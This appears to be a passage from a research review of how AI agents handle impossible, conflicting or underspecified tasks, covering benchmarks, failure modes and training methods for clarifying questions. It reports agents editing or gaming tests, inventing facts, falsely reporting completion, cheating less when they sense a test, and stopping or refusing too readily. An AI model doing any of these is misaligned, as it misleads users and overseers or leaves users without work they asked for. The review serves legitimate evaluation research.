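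In other cases, models answered as if they still had the missing tool. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases and found that in 91 the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that models had memorised answers from the public tests. If so, ordinary scores on those tests would overstate what agents can do.

It is unclear how many of these answers were right. The paper lists 223 impossible tasks that GPT-5.5 "correctly completed", but GPT-5.5 continued on exactly 223 impossible tasks, and the two counts also match for the other models. The list therefore appears to count every continuation, right or wrong. A model can also answer correctly without having memorised a test. For example, it can define a common word without a dictionary.

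### Agents that stop too readily

An agent that always stopped would have a false continue rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how often the agent wrongly stops on possible tasks. Cheng and colleagues don't report that measure. They do report the share of all tasks, possible and impossible, that the agent handled correctly, but this combined score counts wrong stops and failed attempts alike as failures.

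Based on the published task counts, an agent that always stopped would get an average combined score of 36.8%, well below the nine models' 47.2–61.2%. On the τ-bench tasks alone, however, it would score 39.3%, higher than the best model's 37.1%.

The missing measure matters most for the paper's largest improvement. Cheng and colleagues tried splitting the work between a planner, which lists the capabilities a task needs, and an executor, which carries out the plan. The average false continue rate fell from 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone to 17.5% for the same model with GPT-5.5 as its planner. The paper's summary attributes this drop to the split, but GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so much of the improvement may come from having a more careful model do the planning.

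Other pairs did better still:

| Planner | Executor | False continue rate | Planner's rate when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 15.9% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 7.3% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.6% | 57.8% |

The lowest rates came from planners that did badly alone. Listing the required tools may have made these models notice what was missing, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, or the planner's role may have made them object to almost everything. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the pairs ran only on impossible tasks. The pairs' combined scores used the executor's solo results on possible tasks, so even a planner that would have rejected every possible task would not have lowered its pair's score.

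Older tests have also rewarded agents for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that quit immediately would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that correctly refuses a cancellation leaves the database unchanged, and so does one that quits. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), several models scored below 38% on 50 of these airline tasks, including GPT-5 with 30% and o3 with 20%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%.

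Giving up early is a real fault in working agents as well as a way to exploit a test. *Think Before You Act* (2026) identifies it as the main failure in τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks, where the agent has to guide a customer through fixing a device.

### A hint that tasks may be impossible

WebArena provided an early demonstration of the trade-off. It has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, and expects the answer "N/A" when a task is unachievable. One such task asks for the shop's contact number, which the website doesn't give. In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues told models to stop if they believed a task was impossible. They then removed this hint and ran the test again. The percentages imply that 36 of the tasks were unachievable, which gives these counts for GPT-4:

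| Instructions | Achievable tasks completed | Unachievable tasks recognised | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 67 of 776 (8.6%) | 28 of 36 (77.8%) | 11.7% |
| Without the hint | 101 of 776 (13.0%) | 16 of 36 (44.4%) | 14.4% |

The hint helped GPT-4 recognise 12 more unachievable tasks, but it completed 34 fewer achievable ones. With the hint, it wrongly declared about 426 achievable tasks (54.9%) impossible. Most of those mistakes didn't change its score because it would have failed the tasks anyway. Giving up so readily would lower the score far more for an agent that could complete most of the tasks.

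At these success rates, the hint would raise GPT-4's overall score only if more than about 12% of tasks were unachievable, and in WebArena only 4% were. GPT-3.5 gained more from the hint. It recognised 58.3% of the unachievable tasks with the hint and 8.3% without it, and its success on achievable tasks barely changed.

OSWorld (2024) lets an agent choose DONE if it thinks it has finished or FAIL if it thinks the task is infeasible, in addition to moving the mouse and typing. Of the 369 tasks, 30 were infeasible. GPT-4V got five of those right (16.7%), compared with 13.3% of the feasible ones.

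Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents, such as Gemini Pro when it saw only screenshots, chose FAIL readily and so got credit for infeasible tasks. An agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would have scored 8.1% on the whole test, more than any of the Gemini, Claude or open models in the original results but less than the best GPT-4 agent, which reached 12.2%. The rule was still in use in September 2026, when *AnyAct* (2026) reused 198 of the tasks. On the 21 infeasible ones, an agent scored one point if its last action was FAIL and zero otherwise, so an agent that was merely stuck got the same credit as one that had found that the feature didn't exist.

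### Computer-use agents in 2026

Researchers can measure both kinds of mistake by pairing each impossible task with a possible one. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called ConflictGUI, released in September 2026. Its screenshots and instructions come from existing collections of phone tasks, and a language model rewrote each instruction to contain one conflict. Some conflicts are within the instruction itself, such as pressing the delete button to save a file. Others are between the instruction and the screen, such as a request to press the red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent sees one screen and chooses its next action. On a conflicting task, it passes only if it stops and reports failure.

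Each model ran once with its normal instructions and once with an added request to check the instruction's logic and the evidence on the screen:

| Model | Possible tasks, normal → with check | Conflict in the instruction, normal → with check | Conflict with the screen, normal → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% → 76.2% | 4.4% → 50.6% | 1.1% → 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% → 67.2% | 31.5% → 58.5% | 11.5% → 42.2% |
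| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% → 76.6% | 9.4% → 47.0% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% → 84.2% | 0.2% → 0.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

AgentCPM-GUI, a specialised phone agent, was the best of the ten models on possible tasks but the worst at stopping when a task was impossible. The researchers suggest that training specialised agents to produce actions makes them less likely to stop. The conflict appeared in some other models' reasoning, but they acted anyway.

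The reminder reduced these models' success on possible tasks little, if at all, whereas the WebArena hint reduced GPT-4's by about a third. These models are newer than GPT-4, but the tasks also differ in where the evidence is. In ConflictGUI, everything the agent needs is in the instruction or on the current screen. A WebArena agent has to navigate many pages and can easily mistake failing to find something for proof that it doesn't exist.

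ConflictGUI probably overstates how often agents behave badly. An agent that scrolls down to look for a red button fails the test, although a person might do the same. A user who asks to save a file with the delete button clearly wants to save it, but an agent that pressed "save" would also fail. With normal instructions, GPT-5 chose the kind of action the original task called for in about 75% of the conflicting tasks. In at least another 20%, it chose a different kind of action instead of stopping.

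Huang and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly to make stopping more likely. Combined with the reminder, this let Qwen3-VL-32B recognise 84.2% of the conflicts within instructions and 71.4% of those between the instructions and the screen, while its success on possible tasks fell by only one percentage point. They made the change only when the model's activity resembled its activity on earlier conflicting tasks. When they applied it to a smaller Qwen model on every task, success on possible tasks fell from 70.8% to 46.2%.

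Agents do much worse when the conflict appears after several steps. On 50 such tasks, the smaller Qwen model recognised the conflict in 2% with normal instructions, 12% with the reminder, and 36% with both the reminder and the internal change. In one type of task, the agent had to open the right page before it could see that the item it needed wasn't there.

An agent may keep searching despite clear evidence on the page that its goal is unachievable, instead of stopping or inventing a result. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this outcome its own category. The study froze agents' runs at the point where the evidence showed that the goal was unachievable, and used a language model to judge the next step. GPT-4o acted on something invented, such as a button that wasn't there, in 59% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 41%. These figures understate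 how often agents failed to report the problem, because they exclude cases where the agent kept searching. If continued searching earned half marks, as the published scores suggest, GPT-4o kept searching in about a third of cases and reported the problem in only 8%.

WindowsWorld, released in April 2026, tests whole tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Among models without a specialised agent system, GPT-5.2 scored highest on the infeasible tasks, at 25%. UiPath's agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50%. Li and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to judge tasks incomplete, because it finished only 3% of the easiest feasible tasks and none of the others. GPT-5.2's result has the same weakness, since it completed only one of the 169 feasible tasks in the setting where it scored 25%.

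These percentages also come from very few cases. The scores imply that WindowsWorld has only 12 infeasible tasks, so GPT-5.2 got three right and the UiPath agent got six. Gemini 3 Flash without the UiPath system, also working from screenshots, got none of the 12 right but completed 38% of the easiest feasible tasks. Most users would be better off with Gemini 3 Flash alone, provided they checked whether it had finished the task.

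## Telling the user and agreeing on an alternative

An agent that stops at an impossible task avoids delivering a false result, but the user still has a shirt that doesn't fit. To be useful from that point on, the agent has to:

1. name the obstacle, since "the blue shirt has sold out in large" helps the user far more than "I couldn't complete the exchange";
2. offer alternatives that it has checked, such as the same shirt in green;
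3. take in the reply, which may change the task as well as fill a gap;
4. finish the revised task without dropping requirements that the user left alone, such as delivery to the office.

The false continue rate doesn't measure any of these steps, because its runs end once the agent stops. ACCORD tests some of them, and models scored poorly when travel preferences were unachievable.

### AppWorld-UL

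AppWorld-UL, which Chen and colleagues released in July 2026, tests agents through to the revised task. The researchers altered 34 kinds of task by hand from an older test with nine simulated apps, such as Amazon, Venmo and Spotify, spending about six hours on each alteration. Of the 516 resulting tasks, 102 have an infeasible request, 102 have an underspecified request, and 102 require the user's confirmation. Another 186 combine two of these features, and 24 combine all three.

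The infeasible requests show how differently a user can respond to the same kind of news:

- The user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist, and supplies the right address when told.
- The user wants an alarm four days before a flight that leaves this week. That moment has already passed, so they settle for two hours before.
- The user wants to place an order with a gift-card message, which the shop's tools don't support. They decide to place the order themselves, and ask the agent to request the money from their friend instead.

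A language model plays the user, answering from a list of expected questions and answers and telling the agent to decide for itself about anything else. To pass, the agent must leave the apps in the right state and raise every point on the list. The instructions tell agents to ask for help when they are unsure or stuck, and include worked examples. The instructions also describe the task as "doable", which may have made some agents persist with infeasible requests.

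| Model and harness | Infeasible | Underspecified | Confirmation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, writing code | 61.8% | 50.0% | 60.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, function calls | 25.5% | 33.3% | 36.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.5, writing code | 61.8% | 38.2% | 58.8% | 25.7% |
| GLM 5.1, writing code | 51.0% | 36.3% | 66.7% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing code | 34.3% | 25.5% | 48.0% | 17.6% |
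| DeepSeek V4 Pro, function calls | 33.3% | 18.6% | 39.2% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 48.6%. Each scenario comes in several versions with different details, and Claude completed every version in only 30.2% of scenarios.

The mixed tasks seem hard mainly because an agent has to meet more than one requirement. If success on each requirement were independent and every pairing equally common, the separate scores would predict about 31% on mixed tasks for Claude and 26% for GPT-5.5, close to their actual scores.

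Agents noticed obstacles more readily than ambiguities. Claude raised the problem in 81.4% of the infeasible tasks but asked the necessary question in only 61.8% of the underspecified ones. Forwarding an email to a nonexistent address produces an error message, but attaching the first of two notes that fit the user's description does not.

### From the report to the finished task

Each infeasible task has exactly one point to raise, so the published figures show how often an agent reported the obstacle and then went on to finish the job:

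| Model, writing code | Reported the obstacle | Finished the revised task | Finished, as a share of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.4% | 61.8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.4% | 61.8% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.6% | 55.9% | 78% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.4% | 34.3% | 43% |

DeepSeek and Kimi reported obstacles as often as the leading models, but then failed about half of the tasks. They may handle the user's reply badly, or they may be weaker at using the apps. To tell which, researchers would need each model's score on the original tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of those.

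These scores barely reflect whether an agent offers alternatives, the second step on the list above. If an agent says that a white T-shirt is out of stock and asks how to proceed, the simulated user replies with a ranking of other colours. An agent that reports only the obstacle therefore does as well on this test as one that also offers a list of options it has checked. A real customer would often want to know which colours the shop has before choosing one.

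Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with the user's knowledge supplied at the start, and with a user who refused to answer:

| Kind of task | User answers questions | Knowledge supplied in advance | User refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 61.8% | 80.4% | 8.8% |
| Underspecified | 38.2% | 83.3% | 24.5% |
| Confirmation | 58.8% | 76.5% | 22.6% |
| Mixed | 25.7% | 75.2% | 4.3% |
| All | 41.8% | 78.1% | 12.8% |

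Having to find out what it needed through conversation lowered the agent's score from 78.1% to 41.8%. The drop was largest on the mixed tasks, at about 50 points. On underspecified tasks, GPT-5.5 scored only 14 points higher when the user answered questions than when the user refused, because it asked the necessary question in just 51% of these tasks. The true gain is probably a little larger, since a lucky guess counted as a success when the user refused to answer but not when the user would have answered.

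### The same model in two harnesses

In the code harness, the agent writes short Python programs that call the apps' tools. In the function-calling harness, it calls the tools directly through the model's built-in format. The strongest models did much better with code. Claude's overall success fell from 48.6% with code to 27.3% with function calls, and GPT-5.5's fell from 41.8% to 24.2%. DeepSeek's scores changed much less.

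Claude did worse with function calls than with code partly because it reported a smaller share of the obstacles (57.8% against 81.4%). On confirmation tasks, it raised nearly as many of the necessary points with function calls as with code (71.7% against 75.1%) but completed far fewer tasks (36.3% against 60.8%), so most of the loss there came from carrying out the tasks. A program can go through every page of an order history and store the results, which is clumsier to do with separate calls.

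The prompt for the function-calling harness may have contributed to agents' failure to tell the user about obstacles. The model first lists the tools it expects to need, and the prompt's example list omits the tool for messaging the user. A model that copied the example could not have reported an obstacle unless the harness restored the tool. Agents in this harness still raised more than half of the expected points, so most of them must have had the messaging tool.

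### Five ways to fail

Chen and colleagues read the failed runs and describe five recurring faults, without counting them:

- The agent doesn't notice that anything is wrong and carries on.
- It notices, but invents the missing information instead of asking.
- It asks, but so vaguely that the user can't tell what is blocking it.
- It gets a good answer and then forgets an earlier requirement. In the email task, for instance, the user wanted only the announcement forwarded and not the whole thread, a detail that is easy to lose while correcting the address.
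- It asks several things at once and attaches the answers to the wrong questions.

An agent also has to check the user's reply. In one mixed task, the user asks to return some recent purchases and, when the agent asks which ones, says to return everything from the last 32 orders. The account has fewer than 32 orders, so the agent has to tell the user, who then says they meant the last four.

### Asking for approval

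That task then tests whether the agent asks for confirmation. The user has asked it to check before returning anything gift-wrapped, and to mention the product and the order number when it does. Of the two gift-wrapped products, the user decides to keep a pair of hiking socks and return a ukulele, so the agent has to get a separate decision on each and follow it.

Qwen 3.7 Max scored highest on the tasks that tested only confirmation, at 67.7%, ahead of GLM 5.1 and well ahead of Claude. These scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can judge that an action is risky enough to need approval. In the published examples, the user says in advance when to ask, such as when a payment doesn't match the price of the goods. The agent needs only the useful but narrower ability to remember the instruction and recognise when it applies.

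The test's main score also doesn't penalise agents for seeking approval too often. In one task, the user wants to hear about a coffee maker only if it exceeds their budget, and suitable ones are available within it. An agent that asks anyway is told that it didn't need to.

A user's approval means little if the agent made up the information behind it. In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to contact a simulated chief technology officer about taking some code repositories offline for a security inspection. Before deciding, she asked how long they would be offline. The agent told her one to two weeks. Nothing it had seen supported that figure, so any consent she gave would have been based on a made-up estimate.

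### Mistakes, inventions and false reports

Suppose the larger shirt has sold out and the agent's last message is "Your exchange is complete." Several different things may have happened. The agent may have ordered the wrong size by mistake, ordered a medium on purpose without mentioning it, or ordered nothing. People often call all of these lying, but each description of the agent needs its own evidence:

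| Description | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent made an error | A result that differs from what the user asked for |
| It broke an instruction to get its result | The instruction, and a record of how the agent got the result |
| It invented a fact | Everything the agent had seen by then, with nothing to support the fact |
| It misreported its work | The agent's message, and a record that contradicts it |
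| It knowingly misreported its work | Signs that it had recognised the contradiction before writing the message |

The hardest thing to establish is whether the agent knew the item was unavailable. A log can show that the out-of-stock notice was on the screen, but agents can overlook such notices. Written reasoning such as "there is no large, so I'll say it's done" would be strong evidence that the agent knew, but a lack of such reasoning is little evidence that it didn't, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

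MIRAGE-Bench studies invented actions, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from ordinary mistakes, such as opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software. Many of their unachievable goals come from an office-software test whose designers added made-up names to ordinary instructions. In one task, the agent has to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a column that doesn't exist. GPT-4o selected "Company" instead, although it had a tool for reporting that a task was infeasible.

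Other agents responded differently to the same kind of obstacle. One assumed that a button on the page was the nonexistent "Heavy shoulder" column and clicked it. Another was ordering six laptops, reached a setting that the form didn't offer, and started to place the order without it. A third kept scrolling to look for the missing field. A fourth correctly reported that it could not see a field called "Situation since".

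Choosing "Company" would be a sensible guess if the user had mistyped, as real users do. The agent's mistake was substituting a different goal without telling the user.

A model that makes things up less often does not necessarily report problems more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted on something it had made up more often than the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet (63% of cases against 46%), but the published scores imply that it also reported the problem more often (about 21% against 13%). Both models are old, and the judging model agreed with human verdicts on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. The test covers only a single next step, so it can't show what an agent would eventually have told the user.

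### Passing tests that no correct program can pass

Programmers use automatic tests to check whether code works, so an agent that gets the tests to pass appears to have succeeded. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the instructions. In one task, the agent writes a function that counts numbers with a certain property, and the altered test requires an answer of 3 for an input whose correct count is 2. Other tasks keep the original check and add another that contradicts it. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

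Agents in the main experiment had strict instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to it or modify the tests. On larger tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 still passed 76% of those with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the latter and OpenAI's o3 49%. On short, self-contained problems with one altered value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

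Claude models mostly edited the tests, which was forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as writing code that detected the test and returned the value needed to pass, or code that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Another method was to return an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

Three features of the set-up strongly affected these rates:

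- **Wording.** On short problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92% of cases under looser instructions and 1% under the strict ones. For o3 the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger tasks, strict wording helped GPT-5 much less, lowering its rate from 66% to 54%.
- **Access.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without editing them preserved ordinary performance and stopped the commonest method, though not the subtler ones.
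- **A way out.** In the main experiment, an agent whose code failed got the test results back and had to try again, up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less.

The last result matters most for harness design. Under the strict instructions, agents were already supposed to stop, but the harness kept returning them to the task. Once stopping ended the task, most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models disappeared, and their performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

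An agent can cheat on these tasks without misleading the user. If it edits a test and says "I changed this test because it contradicts the specification", it has disobeyed, but it has told the user what it did. ImpossibleBench scores it the same as an agent that hides the change. Measuring how often users would be misled would require comparing the agents' final messages with their code.

Cheating is hard to detect even by checking the code. When Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for it, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger tasks. A user who reads only the agent's summary has much less information to judge by.

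### What Anthropic has measured

Developers run similar tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of impossible tasks on which models "hacked", meaning that they used a shortcut instead of accepting that they couldn't do the task:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No added instruction | Instruction against hacking |
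|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer tasks when it was told not to, but this may be chance. The coding percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so they could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the two models would differ by only three attempts without the added instruction. Both models are several releases old.

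Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as cited in Digital Applied (2026), gives a more direct measure of false reports for newer models. The models had to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and some features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, compared with 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

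This design separates honesty from skill because the session's failures are on record. A model can't raise its score by programming better, as it could if only the finished work were graded. The remaining dishonesty may be harder to spot, however. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it, and a reader would need to know the code to object.

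Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure. When a developer instructs it to assert something it knows is false, it complies more often than other recent Claude models if it considers the harm low. An agent that is truthful about its own work by default could therefore still tell customers that a sold-out shirt is on its way if the company instructs it to.

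Low rates in tests may also make a model look better than it is if it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a quick experiment in one environment, chosen because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier work.

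Across the wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. peralice then looked more closely at the code and found that Fable had misdescribed its solutions. It had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones it used, which changed what the program did.

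## Prompting and training agents to ask

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two ways, both of which can make it less likely to ask clarifying questions. In preference training, raters compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model learns to repeat what scored well.

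### Why training may discourage questions

Elfeki and colleagues point out that neither training on raters' preferences nor reinforcement learning penalises a model for confidently solving the wrong problem. Suppose a user who bought two shirts last week writes, "Return the shirt I bought last week." One reply confirms the return and gives a refund date, while another asks which shirt the user means. The first looks more complete to a rater, who never sees the user's later complaint that the wrong shirt was returned. In reinforcement learning, the tasks usually state everything the model needs, so asking a question cannot raise the score.

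This is a plausible account of why agents ask too little, but nobody outside the big developers can check it against the training of a commercial model. Two experiments on smaller models give it some support. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model on questions about financial tables, and 16% of the questions were ambiguous. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made every request in most of their training data vague. Their model asked more as training went on, even without a reward for asking well, though many of its questions were a burden to answer. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always suppress questions, and its effect probably depends largely on how often users' answers help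 with the training tasks.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

In 2025 Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi published an early remedy, which simulates the next turns of a conversation so that raters can base their preference on them. In the shirt example, the simulation would continue each reply twice, once for a user who meant the blue shirt and once for a user who meant the white one. Of the two replies, only the question can satisfy both users.

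CollabLLM, also from 2025, included later turns of the conversation in its reinforcement learning rewards. Sun and colleagues credit it with improving collaboration with real people, but object that such work mostly ignores the effort of answering an agent's questions. Both methods also leave open whether the question caused the good outcome, because a conversation can go well even after a pointless question.

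### Calculating what to ask about a tool call

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of a question from the format a tool call requires. For example, a tool for returning goods might need an item and a refund method. The agent lists the possible calls and gives each a certainty, which is the product of the scores for its values. A value the user has specified scores 1, and a value with n remaining options scores 1/n.

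With two shirts and three refund methods, each possible call has a certainty of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Learning which shirt the user means would raise that to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, while learning the refund method would raise it to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. The agent scores each question by its gain, minus a penalty if it has already asked about that subject, and asks the highest-scoring question if the score is high enough.

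In this example, the agent would ask about the refund method first because there are more possible refund methods than shirts, though most users would care more about which shirt goes back. This way of choosing questions is a version of the value-of-information rule that treats all wrong calls as equally harmful and all remaining options as equally likely. It therefore needs no estimates of harm or likelihood, but it can't tell a trivial detail from a vital one.

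Suri and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 213 ambiguous requests. "Coverage" is the share of tool calls that were entirely correct:

| Method | Coverage, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| The same, with the tools' requirements in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
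| Calculated questions | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

Three quarters of the improvement in coverage came from a better prompt. The calculation itself added four points, which could be chance given how much the scores varied between requests, but the reduction in questions is too large to be chance. The agent still asked roughly one question per request when nothing was missing.

Suri and colleagues also used the same certainties in training, multiplying the reward for a correct tool call by the agent's certainty and the reward for a correct question by one minus that certainty. In the shirt example, a correct question would earn 5/6 of its full reward and a correct tool call 1/6. Once the user has specified everything, the certainty is 1, so a question earns no reward.

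Researchers trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on When2Call, a set of problems in which it had to choose between asking, calling a tool, declining and answering directly. Its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after training with ordinary rewards. These figures come from the best of three runs, and from tests in which the model wrote its own reply. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible replies, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%. The model may have learned to produce the right kind of reply without becoming much better at telling the situations apart.

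### Rewarding the information in the reply

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June 2026, leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model to ask questions on its behalf. After each tool call, this "clarifier" reads the conversation and either asks the user something or stays silent. During training, the researchers have a written statement of what the user wants. They measure how probable the clarifier finds that statement before and after the exchange:

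Reward = average log-probability of the goal's text with the question and reply − the same average without them

In one case, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay any difference with a gift card. If the clarifier asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the reply repeats what they have already said, the average moves from −3.26 to −3.32, and the question scores −0.05. If it asks how they want to pay, the reply gives the gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the question scores +0.65. That rise means each piece of the goal's text has become nearly twice as probable on average. Asking nothing always scores zero, so the scoring favours silence unless a question is likely to bring out new information.

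The reward does not encourage the clarifier to seek confirmation, since the answer to "Shall I go ahead?" rarely reveals anything new about the goal. An agent that relied on such a clarifier would need a separate rule for seeking approval.

The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks from τ-bench and tested it with five agents. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 calls to the clarifier per task. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The gain was larger on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on retail tasks (1.4 points), even though the clarifier was trained only on retail tasks. But there were only 50 airline tasks.

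Better questions could not have helped Qwen3-8B much further. It completed 17.8% of tasks with the trained clarifier and 18% when the user explained everything in the first message, so nearly all its remaining failures must have had other causes, such as misuse of the tools.

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, also rewards informative replies, but it measures how much a reply raises the probability of the correct answer rather than the probability of the user's goal. It applies to question answering, not to agents that take actions. In their example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for "more context", the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and answers correctly.

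The reward has three parts:

- a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final answer matches the correct one;
- 0.3 × the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer due to the user's reply;
- +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and −0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

If the reply "2019" raised the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 90%, the second part of the reward would be 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. A request for "more context" that produced no new information would score zero on that part but still receive the 0.3 for asking.

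Removing parts of the reward shows what each contributes. All the models below have 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that offers the choice of asking | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Prompt that requires a question first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitating examples of clarification | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
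| Reward for correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With the reward for informative replies | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the reward for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The reward for timing had the largest effect on whether the model asked questions, and the reward for information made its questions more useful. The timing reward requires each training request to be labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, and few collections of real requests have these labels.

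The full version also asks many needless questions, because clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16 of 100 requests were ambiguous, it would ask questions for about 14 of those and 22 of the 84 clear ones. When Li and colleagues applied the same training to a different model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked questions for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, or roughly 13 and three of the same 100 requests. The choice of starting model therefore mattered a great deal, though each result comes from a single training run.

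A further experiment may expose a weakness in the June method. CIGAsk takes its probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, so the measure stays fixed during training. When Li and colleagues instead used the model being trained, as the June method does, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

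*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how useful a question is, since an informative reply is not always useful. From the same point in a task, the agent makes several attempts that begin with the question and several without it. The question's value is the average score with it minus the average score without it. If four in five attempts succeed after the agent asks which shirt the user means, and two in five succeed otherwise, the question's value is 0.4.

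"Carrying on" includes any questions the agent would later have asked by itself, so prompting it to ask something it was about to ask anyway adds little value. An agent also gains more from asking as it gets better at using answers, so CLEAT repeats the comparisons throughout training. It trains the agent on the results and trains a small controller to predict the value of each possible question. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The user's time lowers a question's value only if the test itself penalises it.

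With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its test settings. On a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 42.3% for reinforcement learning on task results alone. It still scored 59.5% without the controller, so most of the gain came from improvement in the agent itself. CLEAT also did better than CollabLLM on every measure where Huang and colleagues compared the two.

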